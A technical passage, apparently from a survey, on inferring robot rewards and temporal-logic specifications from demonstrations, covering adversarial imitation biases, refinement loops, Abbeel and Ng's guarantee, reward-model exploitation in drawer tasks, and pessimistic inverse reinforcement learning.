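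A habit that appears in every recording is harder to detect. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes using the variation between demonstrations to judge how well they specify each feature. A feature that hardly varies counts as well specified. If a feature varies widely, the robot says in ordinary language what it is unsure about and asks for another demonstration. This helps find preferences that people didn't demonstrate, perhaps because the movement was difficult. But the worker's distance from the left-hand wall would also hardly vary, so the habit would count as well specified. To expose it, someone has to ask the worker why they drive there, or watch them deliver when boxes block the wall.

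### Traces of the recording

Some features come from the recording process rather than from how anyone performed the task. Liang and colleagues give their model eight frames from each trajectory so it cannot use length as a sign of quality. They also found that people often keep recording for several frames after finishing. Since the labels mark only the last frame as a success, those extra frames would have taught the model that a completed task was unfinished, so the researchers inspected ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task ended. The setting can also distinguish trajectories. When Hwang and colleagues gave the preferred trajectories a different background colour and then swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 23 per cent.

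The length of a run can affect training even if nobody includes it as a feature. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, analysed this effect in adversarial imitation learning, Ho and Ermon's approach of training a policy on a discriminator's output. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert, three common ways to turn D into a reward are

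r = −log(1 − D), which is always positive,
r = log D, which is always negative,
r = log D − log(1 − D), which can have either sign.

In most implementations the reward is zero after a run ends. If the reward is always positive during the run, ending it means losing further reward, so the learner benefits from staying alive or going round in circles. If the reward is always negative, every extra step lowers the total, so the learner benefits from ending the run early, even by falling over. A reward that can be positive or negative often creates the same incentive to end runs early at the start of training, because the discriminator can easily recognise an untrained policy and so gives it negative rewards.

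Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first case with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and only then to the goal. The best possible discriminator for these two runs gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the final move and D = 0 for the move back. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. For a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

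expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78
learner: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 ≈ 2.44.

The detour scores higher even though the discriminator correctly identifies the backward move as something the expert never does. If these rewards stayed fixed, going back and forth forever would yield about 35. A real discriminator keeps changing as the learner does, but the reward never becomes negative, so it never penalizes wasted time.

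The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained the simulated one-legged hopper with an untrained discriminator that always returned 0.5, so each step earned the same positive reward. The policy reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because a run ends when the hopper falls and staying upright therefore earns more reward. For a simulated arm that had to reach or push a block quickly, a positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

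They fix this by adding a state that means "the run has ended" and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. If that reward is ρ, ending a run is worth γρ/(1 − γ) instead of zero. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, this is 49.5, enough to make finishing more attractive than going back and forth in the example. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues later trained more than 500,000 agents with different settings for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). In five of their ten tasks, run length varied and longer runs were associated with better behaviour. The always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, but this advantage disappeared when the extra state was added. This suggests that much of the earlier success came from the sign of the reward and not from imitation.

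The problem persists in newer methods. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a robot whose supervisor can press an emergency stop. When the training procedure treated a stop as the true end of a run, the policy learned to avoid interventions even when the added reward was zero everywhere, and its success rate fell sharply. Treating the stop as a break in the recording solved this, because the estimated value of the next state still counted.

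Run length can affect pass-or-fail formulas even though they have no rewards to accumulate. For example, the formula "the run ends within 100 seconds" perfectly separates the worker's deliveries from random runs that last two minutes. Cutting all recordings to the same length prevents this formula from separating them, but it may also cut off the delivery.

### What larger reward models changed

Tien and colleagues' policies mostly failed in obvious ways. Since then, researchers have trained much more useful reward models on large collections of robot videos. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) report evidence that a reward model's accuracy does predict how well policies learn from it. They took versions of one reward model from different stages of training, measured each version's errors on held-out recordings, and used it to train policies on three simulated tasks. The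 correlation between accuracy and policy success was 0.83.

On a physical robot, Lee and colleagues' finished model raised the success rate from 5 to 50 per cent at moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 80 per cent at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, the rates were 75 and 90 per cent. The model was accurate partly because they added better negative examples, pairing successful videos with instructions that the robot had not carried out and cutting other videos short. Without these additions, a smaller version's average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

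The correlation is good evidence against using an inaccurate reward model. But the comparison includes the original model before any robot training as well as partly trained versions, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between bad and adequate models. It doesn't show that an accurate model has no errors that a policy can exploit. The general reason, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that held-out accuracy applies to the distribution of the test data, while optimisation moves the policy to a different one.

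One error of this kind persisted in larger models. Liang and colleagues criticised RoboReward for often giving the highest score to a robot that picked up the wrong object. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) then found much the same fault in Robometer, Liang and colleagues' own model. In Luo and colleagues' test, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2 per cent of runs and opened only the upper drawer in 14.1 per cent.

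| Reward used for training | Change in success, percentage points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

An engineer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that Robometer worked. The usual accuracy test is reassuring too. If one picks a success and a failure at random, Robometer scores the success higher with probability 0.85. For a success and a wrong-drawer failure, the probability is 0.54, little better than a coin toss. Wrong-drawer runs make up only 17 per cent of the failures, and Robometer ranks successes above the others about 91 per cent of the time, so the average hides the problem:

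0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

A simple model of training explains why both outcomes become more common. Suppose training maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the initial policy. The best new policy then multiplies the initial probability of each trajectory by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Successes in the drawer task have a mean reward of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, so the remaining failures average about 0.18. If every run had the average reward of its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise to about 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures to 23 per cent, both at the expense of runs that achieve little. A wrong outcome can therefore spread without scoring higher than success, as long as it scores higher than the behaviour it replaces.

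That comparison depends on the task. In a second experiment, a robot had to stack a red cube while a similar decoy stood nearby. The initial policy chose between them mainly by position, so training could reinforce wrong stacks as well as correct ones. When the decoy stood in the position that Robometer scored higher, training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. When the cubes were swapped, training eliminated wrong stacks. Luo and colleagues had predicted both results from runs of the initial policy. On a physical robot, drawer policies trained in simulation with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24 per cent of 120 trials, compared with 8 per cent before training and 10 per cent after training on true completion.

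Robometer's training data include videos paired with the wrong instruction, but most of those videos probably show a different kind of task. Luo and colleagues recommend adding near misses that show the same action on another object in the same scene. They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated run, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rerendered the images and scored the new ones, so the robot no longer got any reward for opening the wrong drawer. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with the true reward.

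Before training, they run the initial policy, label each type of outcome, and compare the mean rewards. This test correctly predicted the direction of the effect in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. However, it can assess only failures that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label. Tien and colleagues' spinning arm reached speeds far beyond those in the recordings, so the same test on those recordings would probably have missed this failure.

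## Refining the specification with the learner's own trajectories

Failures like Tien and colleagues' spinning arm appear only after someone trains a policy on the faulty specification. A refinement loop uses these failures by adding the policy's trajectories to the negative examples.

### The loop step by step

The loop needs demonstrations, a language, and a way to train a policy for any formula in that language. The first negative examples can be random runs.

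1. Fit the shortest formula that every demonstration satisfies and every negative example violates.
2. Train a policy to satisfy that formula.
3. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
4. Add the trajectories to the negative examples. Nobody checks whether they were good.
5. Return to step 1. Stop when no formula separates the two sets, or when time runs out.

Kasenberg and Scheutz stopped after the first step and never trained a policy on the resulting formula.

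The loop must keep the negative examples from earlier policies. Suppose a robot should reach a goal and never cross a hazard, and the loop uses only the latest policy's runs as negative examples. A policy trained on the formula "reach the goal" cuts across the hazard. The formula "never cross the hazard" is enough to reject those runs, but a policy trained on it stays at the start. "Reach the goal" is enough to reject the new runs, so the loop returns to its first formula and repeats the same two mistakes forever.

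In ILCL, which learns constraints for a robot whose task reward is already known, Cho and colleagues avoid this cycle by scoring each formula on the trajectories of all earlier policies. The score is the share of those trajectories that the formula rejects, or zero if it rejects any demonstration. They add a new run to the set of trajectories only if it satisfies the current formula. This excludes runs in which training failed, so every new negative example is either a bad run that the current formula wrongly accepts or a good run.

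An engineer who can already write down the task can grade the learner's runs instead of rejecting them all. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, start from several given formulas and alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. Their earlier method inferred a reward from the demonstrations and left it fixed. With the new method, the learner can discover undemonstrated behaviour that satisfies the formulas better. But the method refines the reward and not the formulas, so it can't correct a mistake in the formulas.

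### A hazard on the shortest route

In this example, a run ends when the same robot reaches the goal. The intended formula is F *goal* ∧ G ¬*hazard*. All the demonstrations go around the hazard, but fitting them against a small batch of random runs has produced only F *goal*.

One random run in 1,000 reaches the goal, and half of those runs cross the hazard on the way. A random run is therefore a counterexample to the fitted formula with probability 1/2,000. The chance that 500 further random runs contain at least one is

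1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^500 ≈ 22 per cent.

Raising this to 95 per cent takes about 6,000 random runs. By then, the data will almost certainly also include random runs that reached the goal safely. As in the corridor, these runs count as negative examples, so the intended formula no longer separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

| Random runs | Chance of at least one counterexample | Chance of a counterexample and no safe success |
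|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22% | 17% |
| 1,400 | 50% | 25% |
| 6,000 | 95% | 5% |

The last column never rises above 25 per cent, however many runs the engineer collects.

A policy trained on F *goal* reaches the goal nearly every time. Even if it chose between the two routes in the same proportion as random behaviour, half of its runs would be counterexamples, and the chance of seeing at least one in five runs would be 97 per cent. Training also usually favours speed. Suppose the route across the hazard takes 7 steps, the safe route takes 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. A reward of 1 at the goal is then worth 0.95^7 = 0.70 by the short route and 0.95^10 = 0.60 by the safe one. The best policy therefore crosses the hazard, so its first run is a counterexample.

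Refitting now has to reject that run too. "Reach the goal" accepts it, and "never cross the hazard" rejects it but accepts the random runs that wandered near the start. Requiring both conditions rejects both kinds of run and accepts every demonstration. A search that prefers short formulas would write this as ¬*hazard* U *goal*, which accepts the same trajectories because a run ends when it reaches the goal. A policy trained on this formula takes the 10-step route. The loop will still label that policy's runs as negative examples, which causes problems once the formula is correct.

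Comparing one run with 6,000 leaves out the runs needed to train the learner. A learner that explores at random needs 1,000 runs on average to reach the goal for the first time. The loop's advantage is clearer when the error is rare even among successful runs. If only one in 1,000 successful random runs crossed the hazard, an engineer would need about three million random runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a counterexample, while a planner with a map would find the short route as easily as before.

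The example also depends on the hazard lying on the faster route. F *goal* doesn't favour either route, so the learner prefers the faster one only because of the discount factor.

### Shortcuts the expert avoided

The missing clause came from inferring that something probably forbids the shortcut the expert passed up, which is the same inference Chou and colleagues draw from detours. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use it to learn constraints by forbidding highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but did not.

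They warn that this typically forbids too much. A rule like "follow the expert's exact path" rules out the shortcut just as well as "never cross the hazard" does. To avoid this, they use demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety rule. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Its path differs between the two tasks, so a rule that prescribes one path doesn't fit both.

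*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) also combines tasks. Its method samples unsafe trajectories that respect the robot's known physical limits, start and goal, then searches for a forbidden region consistent with both these trajectories and the safe demonstrations.

Cho and colleagues adapted Kim, Swamy and colleagues' approach to temporal logic. In their navigation task, where the agent has to avoid red regions throughout and blue ones until it reaches green, the known reward draws it towards the goal, through red regions if they are in the way and the current formula doesn't forbid it. Leaving out the exact distances, the formula learned from 20 demonstrations was

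(G ¬*red* ∧ ¬*blue*) U *green*.

The "always" clause is inside the "until", but it still covers the whole run, because requiring "always off red" at the first step forbids red at every later step. The only exception is a run that starts in a green region, which satisfies the formula immediately.

The method compares the policies from all rounds and returns the formula whose policy acts most like the expert in the states from the demonstrations. It doesn't automatically keep the last formula, because the number of rounds is limited and the alternating training can be unstable.

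### A proof for rewards

None of this proves that a refinement loop will stop, or that its final policy will be any good. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved both, under certain assumptions, when the specification is a reward function, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

They assume that the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For any policy π, let μ(π) be the list of its average discounted feature totals:

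μ(π) = average of Σ γ^*t* φ(*s_t*) over runs of π,

where φ(*s_t*) is the list of feature values at step *t*. If the weights are *w*, the average reward of the policy is *w* · μ(π), which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. The totals therefore contain everything needed to compute the policy's score under any reward of this kind.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it looks for the weights under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the widest margin:

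*t* = max over *w* with length at most 1 of min over earlier policies *j* of *w* · (μ_E − μ_*j*).

μ_E is the expert's list of totals, estimated from the demonstrations. This is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two sets of points. In this case, it separates the expert from the earlier policies. If the margin *t* is at most a chosen tolerance ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it trains an optimal policy for the new weights, adds it to the earlier policies and repeats.

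The hazard example takes two rounds of training. The two features are "at the goal" and "on the hazard". If the short route crosses the hazard at step 4, its hazard total is 0.95^4, or about 0.81.

| Policy | Goal total | Hazard total | Weights found next (goal, hazard) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.60 | 0 | | |
| Starting policy, never leaves the start area | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
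| After round 1, takes the short route | 0.70 | 0.81 | (0.76, −0.65) | 0.45 |
| After round 2, takes the safe route | 0.60 | 0 | none needed | 0 |

The first reward is "reach the goal". The policy trained on it scores 0.70, more than the expert's 0.60, so no reward based on the goal alone can put the expert ahead of both earlier policies. The algorithm therefore has to penalise the hazard. After the second round, the learner's totals match the expert's, and the loop stops.

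### Matching the expert without knowing the reward

When the algorithm stops, the margin is at most ε. For every set of weights of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list then scores no more than ε below the expert. The true weights are one such set, so at least one policy is nearly as good as the expert under the true reward.

The theorem doesn't identify that policy, because the answer depends on the unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest having a designer inspect the policies and choose one, and show that *k* + 1 of them are always enough to inspect. Alternatively, a computer can find a mixture of policies whose average totals are within ε of the expert's. Before each run, the robot picks one policy at random with the right probabilities and follows it to the end. Under the true weights *w**, the difference between the mixture and the expert is

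|*w** · μ − *w** · μ_E| ≤ length of *w** × length of (μ − μ_E) ≤ ε.

This bound does not depend on the true weights, because their length is at most 1. Two policies with the same feature totals get the same score under every reward built from those features, so the learner does not need to find the true reward. In the hazard example, the safe route scores higher than the short one whenever the penalty for the hazard is more than about an eighth of the reward for the goal. The learned penalty is 0.86 times the goal reward. The worker's real penalty could be a fifth of it or fifty times as much, and the mixture would still match the expert.

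Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after at most

O( *k* / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( *k* / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(…) hides a constant factor. The bound is very loose. They tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with 64 features and γ = 0.99. For a tolerance of 1 per cent of the largest possible total for a feature, the formula in their proof allows more than eight million rounds. Their graph of convergence on this grid covers 30. A second theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for the guarantee to hold with high probability when the expert's totals are only estimates. In the grid experiment, a few demonstrations were enough to come close to the expert, far fewer than copying the expert's actions required.

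They also tried the algorithm on a simulated motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including avoiding other cars, hitting as many as possible, and staying in the middle lane whatever was ahead. After 30 rounds, they picked a policy for each style by inspection. Each reproduced its style, at least qualitatively, but there was no true reward to score the policies with, and picking them by inspection probably improved the results.

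The learned weights for the middle-lane style show why matching behaviour is different from recovering an objective. The driver ignored other cars and so sometimes hit them. The learned policy had a similar collision rate, but the learned reward gave collisions a small positive weight (+0.009, compared with 0.81 for being in the middle lane), which taken literally rewards crashing. Abbeel and Ng say their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, although they found that most of them made intuitive sense.

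### Features and environment

The guarantee covers only rewards that the chosen features can express. Without the hazard feature, the loop in the example stops after one round of training. The goal totals are 0.60 for the expert, 0 for the starting policy and 0.70 for the short route. A mixture that takes the short route six times out of seven, and otherwise stays near the start, has a goal total of exactly 0.60. It matches the expert on the only remaining feature, but it crosses the hazard in 86 per cent of runs. A designer who inspected the two policies in the mixture would find that one achieves nothing and the other crosses the hazard.

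Abbeel and Ng prove that the loss of performance from imperfect features is at most proportional to the largest difference, in any state, between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the features. When the hazard feature is missing, that difference can be as large as the whole penalty for the hazard, so the bound offers little protection.

The proof also applies only to the environment in which the policies ran, because the feature totals depend on its layout. Suppose someone uses the learned weights, 0.76 and −0.65, to train a robot in another building. There, the short route crosses the hazard at step 1 and reaches the goal at step 2, while the safe route takes 60 steps. The short route scores about 0.07 under the learned reward and the safe one about 0.035, so the new policy crosses the hazard. If the worker's true weights were 0.2 and −0.8, the short route would score −0.58 under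 them. The learned reward worked in the first building because the safe route there was only three steps longer than the short one.

The theorem applies only to rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, so it doesn't cover rewards represented by neural networks either. Tien and colleagues' 50 unsuccessful rounds of refinement therefore don't contradict it.

### Two networks for signal temporal logic

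*Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), presents a refinement loop for signal temporal logic, the language with measured quantities and robustness scores. They argue that recorded failures can't cover everything that might go wrong. A designer can record a car running a red light, but the car might also stop far too early, or keep speeding up and braking.

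Their *inference network* represents a formula. It takes a trajectory and returns a smooth estimate of its robustness with the correct sign, based on Li, Cai and colleagues' method. Training adjusts its parameters to minimise

average of max(0, *m* − label × robustness) + β₁ × complexity − β₂ × *m*.

The label is +1 for demonstrations and −1 for negative examples. The first term penalises any trajectory that isn't on the correct side by at least the margin *m*. The second term favours simple formulas, and the third a wide margin. Ordinary gradient descent tended to get stuck, so Liu and colleagues combined it with a global search.

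The *policy network* chooses the controls. It has a memory because a temporal task can depend on the past. For example, a robot that shuttles between two regions has to track which one it visited last. Training adjusts this network to maximise the average robustness of the current formula, while the inference network stays fixed. The loop needs no further interaction with the real environment, because the equations of the robot's motion are known and the behaviour of everything around it comes from the recordings.

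One way to refine a learned specification is to train a policy on it, generate new trajectories with that policy, label them all negative, and retrain the inference network on the enlarged data set. If there are no negative examples at the start, a policy with random parameters generates the first ones. These steps repeat until the inference network can no longer reduce the misclassification rate to zero, which is taken to mean that the learner's trajectories can't be distinguished from the expert's.

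That stopping rule is weaker than Abbeel and Ng's. Suppose the language contains the intended formula and every demonstration satisfies it. If no formula separates the demonstrations from the negative trajectories, the intended formula must accept at least one negative trajectory. The rule can therefore apply when only one of hundreds of negative trajectories is good. It can also apply when a separating formula exists but the search fails to find it.

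### The car that stopped too far ahead

In one of Liu and colleagues' two experiments, a simulated self-driving car approaches a crosswalk in fog. Another vehicle, slightly ahead in the next lane, blocks the car's view of any pedestrian, so the car has to work out from that vehicle's braking whether someone is crossing.

The data set contained 800 trajectories of 57 time steps, with 200 of each of four kinds. In the two good kinds, the car stopped when the other vehicle stopped, or kept going when the other vehicle did. In the two bad kinds, the car stopped for no reason or failed to slow down for a pedestrian.

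After the first round, the car did stop for pedestrians, but it drove so fast that it came to rest far ahead of the other vehicle. The other vehicle stops just before the crosswalk, so the car was probably on it or beyond it. None of the recorded negative examples contained this mistake. The first policy's runs did, and they joined the negative examples. After three rounds, the formula was

(G[45,47] *v_other* > 2.35 ∧ G[20,57] *v_car* > 1.31 ∧ G[24,46] *v_car* < 5.55)
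∨ (F[42,55] *v_other* < 2.94 ∧ F[20,57] *v_car* < 0.01 ∧ G[24,46] *v_car* < 5.55).

The numbers in square brackets are the time steps to which each operator applies, and *v* is speed. The first line requires the car to keep moving when the other vehicle keeps moving, and the second requires it to come to a stop when the other vehicle slows down. Both lines limit the car's speed to 5.55 between steps 24 and 46. Liu and colleagues credit this limit with correcting the early mistake. The general speed limit of 10 that they had written by hand would have allowed the car to go almost twice as fast during those steps.

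Refinement succeeded here in finding and correcting a dangerous behaviour that nobody had recorded. But the new clause limits the car's speed at certain times, and what matters is where the car stops. The formula doesn't mention the positions of the two vehicles, although the data included them. The limit works for this road and these starting positions, but if the crosswalk were much closer, a car that obeyed the limit could still overshoot.

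In the recordings, the other vehicle always satisfies exactly one of the formula's two conditions on its speed. But a vehicle travelling at a steady 2.5 would satisfy both, and the formula would then allow the car either to stop or to drive on.

A readable formula makes some changes easy. Liu and colleagues imagined roadworks with a speed limit of 4, which the demonstrations would have broken. They lowered the hand-written limit from 10 to 4 and retrained the policy, which then obeyed both the new limit and the learned rules. *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, keeps the same basic method. Its abstract gives this kind of adaptation more prominence, describing how to handle unfamiliar scenarios by editing the formula and fine-tuning the policy.

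### The obstacle that the formula left out

In the other experiment, a small wheeled robot had to visit region A or region B, then go to region C, and always avoid an obstacle. Liu and colleagues used 300 demonstrations of 20 steps and no recorded failures. They gave the inference network the robot's distance from the centre of each region and of the obstacle at every step. After four rounds, the formula was

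(F[2,14] *d_A* < 1.5 ∨ F[4,12] *d_B* < 0.86) ∧ F[12,20] *d_C* < 0.69.

The formula requires the robot to come within 1.5 of the centre of A or 0.86 of the centre of B, and later within 0.69 of the centre of C. Its time windows largely enforce this order. But it omits the obstacle, although every demonstration avoided it and the robot's distance from it was among the inputs. Liu and colleagues explain that the formula could classify the data without the obstacle, and that their method favours simple formulas.

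This explanation is correct, but it doesn't account for why four rounds of the learner's own runs didn't make the clause necessary. The clause would have become necessary only if the policy had visited the right regions and hit the obstacle on the way. Liu and colleagues report that the final policy completed the task and tended to go through B from every starting point. If the route through B avoids the obstacle, such a policy produces no counterexample.

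Training also gave Liu and colleagues' robot no reason to take shortcuts or move towards the obstacle. The policy maximises robustness, which depends on how close the robot gets to the centres of the regions and not on how soon it arrives within the time windows. The clause for C can contribute at most 0.69, so the robot need not pass closer than 0.17 to the centre of B to get the highest possible score. By contrast, the discount factor in the hazard example rewarded the dangerous route, and the known reward in Cho and colleagues' navigation task drew the agent towards the goal through any red region in the way.

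The policy may therefore work well in that environment even though its formula is incomplete. The missing condition can cause problems when someone reuses the formula. A monitor based on it would raise no alarm if the robot hit the obstacle after visiting B and then went on to C. If someone moved the obstacle onto the route between B and C, nothing in the formula would make a new policy avoid it. An engineer could add the condition by hand, as Liu and colleagues did with the speed limit, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

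## When refinement stops too early or makes the specification worse

Liu and colleagues' formula probably left out the obstacle because hitting it would not have helped any policy in the loop. Refinement can also fail because the learner cannot find the behaviour that would expose an error, or because the loop continues after the specification is correct and treats good runs as failures. These problems need different responses.

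### A hazard on the longer route

In the hazard example, the loop found the missing clause because the route across the hazard was three steps shorter than the safe one. Suppose instead that the route across the hazard takes 13 steps and the safe route takes 10. The demonstrators take the safe route, and fitting against a few random runs again produces F *goal*. With γ = 0.95, reaching the goal is worth 0.60 by the safe route and 0.51 across the hazard, so the first policy takes the safe route. Its runs are identical to the demonstrations, so the loop stops after one round and returns F *goal*.

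This result looks correct because the policy succeeds every time. As with Liu and colleagues' obstacle, the missing clause matters only when conditions change, for example if boxes later block the safe route. Further rounds in the same building can't reveal the problem, because the fastest way to satisfy the wrong formula there is also the correct behavior.

### When the learner matches the expert

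The adversarial method of Ho and Ermon has the same limit, and a short calculation shows why. Let d_E(*s*, *a*) and d_π(*s*, *a*) be how often the expert and the learner take action *a* in state *s*, and let D again be the discriminator's estimated probability that they came from the expert. Training the discriminator maximises

Σ [d_E(*s*, *a*) log D(*s*, *a*) + d_π(*s*, *a*) log(1 − D(*s*, *a*))].

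Each state and action has its own term in the sum, which is largest when d_E/D = d_π/(1 − D). The best discriminator is therefore

D(*s*, *a*) = d_E(*s*, *a*) / (d_E(*s*, *a*) + d_π(*s*, *a*)),

as *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) also states. If a certain state and action make up 30 per cent of the expert's steps and 10 per cent of the learner's, D is 0.75. When the two frequencies are equal, D is 0.5.

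Ho and Ermon show that the learner's best response is to match the expert's frequencies, and that only one policy has any given set of frequencies, so a learner that matches them exactly has copied the expert. But D is then 0.5 everywhere from the start to the goal. The reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69 throughout, and the reward log D − log(1 − D) is zero. A new policy trained from scratch on either reward would learn nothing about the goal. On the hazard, where neither the expert nor the learner goes, both frequencies are zero and the objective doesn't determine D.

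Earlier discriminators may have contained more information, for example those trained while the learner was still crossing the hazard. That is another reason to keep old runs. Orsini and colleagues got the best results when they drew negative examples from as large a store of past runs as possible.

Some researchers accept that they won't recover the true reward. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) starts training from a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the expert would take each action. This is enough to train a copy of the expert. In the five-cell corridor, however, this reward discourages moving left and doesn't depend on which cell the robot is in.

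A weak discriminator gives an output near 0.5 even when the learner hasn't matched the expert. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained a simulated robot to play Klask, a tabletop game in which two players push a ball with magnetic pegs. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing, and its accuracy was 55 to 60 per cent. But the learner played badly, mostly drifting towards the centre of the board.

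The learner's movements were also easy to tell from the expert's. Its speed commands were at the limit of 1 metre per second in 99.65 per cent of steps, while the expert's never exceeded 0.2. The researchers had paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on the learner's data rose above 75 per cent, which may partly explain why it did so poorly. They warn that the difference in speeds makes it hard to say why the learner failed.

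### False rewards that the learner cannot find

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree of choices to show how the search for counterexamples can fail. At every step, the learner goes left or right. The expert always goes left, and the true reward is 1 at the leftmost end point and zero everywhere else. The learned reward can give points at any end point, so in each round the fitting step may put a reward of 1 on both the expert's end point and one that nobody has visited, since no recording contradicts the second reward.

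With 20 choices, the tree has 2^20, or 1,048,576, end points. A learner that explores at random needs about 524,000 runs on average to reach one of the two that are rewarded, and each additional choice doubles that number. If the learner finds the false reward, the next refit can move that reward to another unvisited end point.

An engineer can recognise this problem by scoring the learner with the reward it was trained on. In the tree, the demonstrations score 1 and the learner nearly always scores 0, but in the example with the longer hazardous route, the learner scores as well as the demonstrators. Refitting helps little when the search has failed, because the new negative examples only show more aimless wandering.

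Poor results can come from a badly chosen training setting. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, trained a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. Its task was to put an object on a plate, and its reward came from a discriminator that compared its joint positions with those of a stronger robot policy. With a low learning rate, which makes each update to the policy small, success stayed at 26.2 per cent, the same as before training. With a learning rate 25 times as high and the same kind of discriminator, it reached 68.8 per cent. The runs also differed in length, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison suggests that refining the reward would have been the wrong response to the first result.

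Wu and colleagues discuss three ways to reduce the search:

- **Start some runs from states in the demonstrations.** The number of trials then no longer grows exponentially with the number of choices. This is easy in a simulator, but nobody can place a real robot halfway through a backflip.
- **Add the demonstrations to the learner's own training data.** On four simulated movement tasks, the learner then reached 90 per cent of the expert's performance within 140 to 299 rounds. Without the demonstrations, it needed 331 rounds on one task and didn't get there on the other three before training ended. In the tree, however, it would still have to try every path to learn that most are worthless.
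- **Assume that unfamiliar actions are bad.** This is the remedy they propose. The learner estimates the long-term value of each action, and the method keeps that estimate low for actions missing from the data. In the tree, the value of going right becomes −1/(1 − γ), or −100 for γ = 0.99, so the learner goes left without searching the other paths.

The last approach is called pessimism. The learner still adds its own runs to the data, so it can learn to recover from small mistakes.

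Pessimism improves the policy without correcting the specification. A learner that always goes left copies the expert and never visits the false reward, so the false reward remains. This isn't a flaw in Wu and colleagues' method, since they want to match the expert's performance. But someone who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere needs a learner that searches for errors in the reward. One solution is to train two policies, a cautious one to deploy and a bolder one to find counterexamples in simulation.

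### One round too many

The loop can also make an already correct specification worse. In the original hazard example, the route across the hazard takes 7 steps and the safe one takes 10. Suppose the demonstrators walk the safe route slowly, taking 12 steps, and the language has timed operators like those in Liu and colleagues' formulas.

| Round | Formula | Policy trained on it | Effect of adding its runs to the negatives |
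|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F *goal* | Crosses the hazard in 7 steps | Corrects the formula |
| 2 | ¬*hazard* U *goal* (intended) | Takes the safe route in 10 steps | Makes the formula worse |
| 3 | F[12,20] *goal* | Arrives at step 12 by either route | Depends on the route |

The runs from round 2 do everything the demonstrators wanted, but the loop labels them as failures. They now differ from the demonstrations only in the number of steps. The third formula requires the robot to be at the goal at some step from 12 to 20. Since a run ends when the robot reaches the goal, this formula rejects every run that arrives before step 12.

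The requirement to be slow also rejects the old runs across the hazard, because they took only 7 steps. The hazard clause is then no longer needed to separate the two sets, so a search biased toward short formulas drops it. The refit has added a pointless requirement and removed the safety condition that the loop had just found.

The next policy can cross the hazard and wait for five steps, or take the safe route and wait for two. Both are worth 0.95^12, or about 0.54. If it crosses the hazard, another refit may restore the clause. If it takes the safe route, its runs may be indistinguishable from the demonstrations, in which case the loop stops with the wrong formula.

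A less expressive language would have prevented this. If none of its formulas could count to 12, the loop would have found no separating formula after round 2 and kept the correct specification.

Real demonstrations differ from a learner's runs in similar ways. In two tasks studied by Orsini and colleagues, people used a simulated hand to open a door or hammer in a nail, and chose when to stop. The learner's runs always lasted 200 steps. Showing the discriminator actions as well as states usually helped when the demonstrations came from a trained policy, but made the results worse when they came from people. Orsini and colleagues suspect this happened because the learner had to make similar movements at a different speed. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies the general case where no policy available to the learner can reproduce the expert's behavior. A discriminator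 can then always find some difference, even when the learner does the task as well as it can.

### Discriminators that memorise the scene

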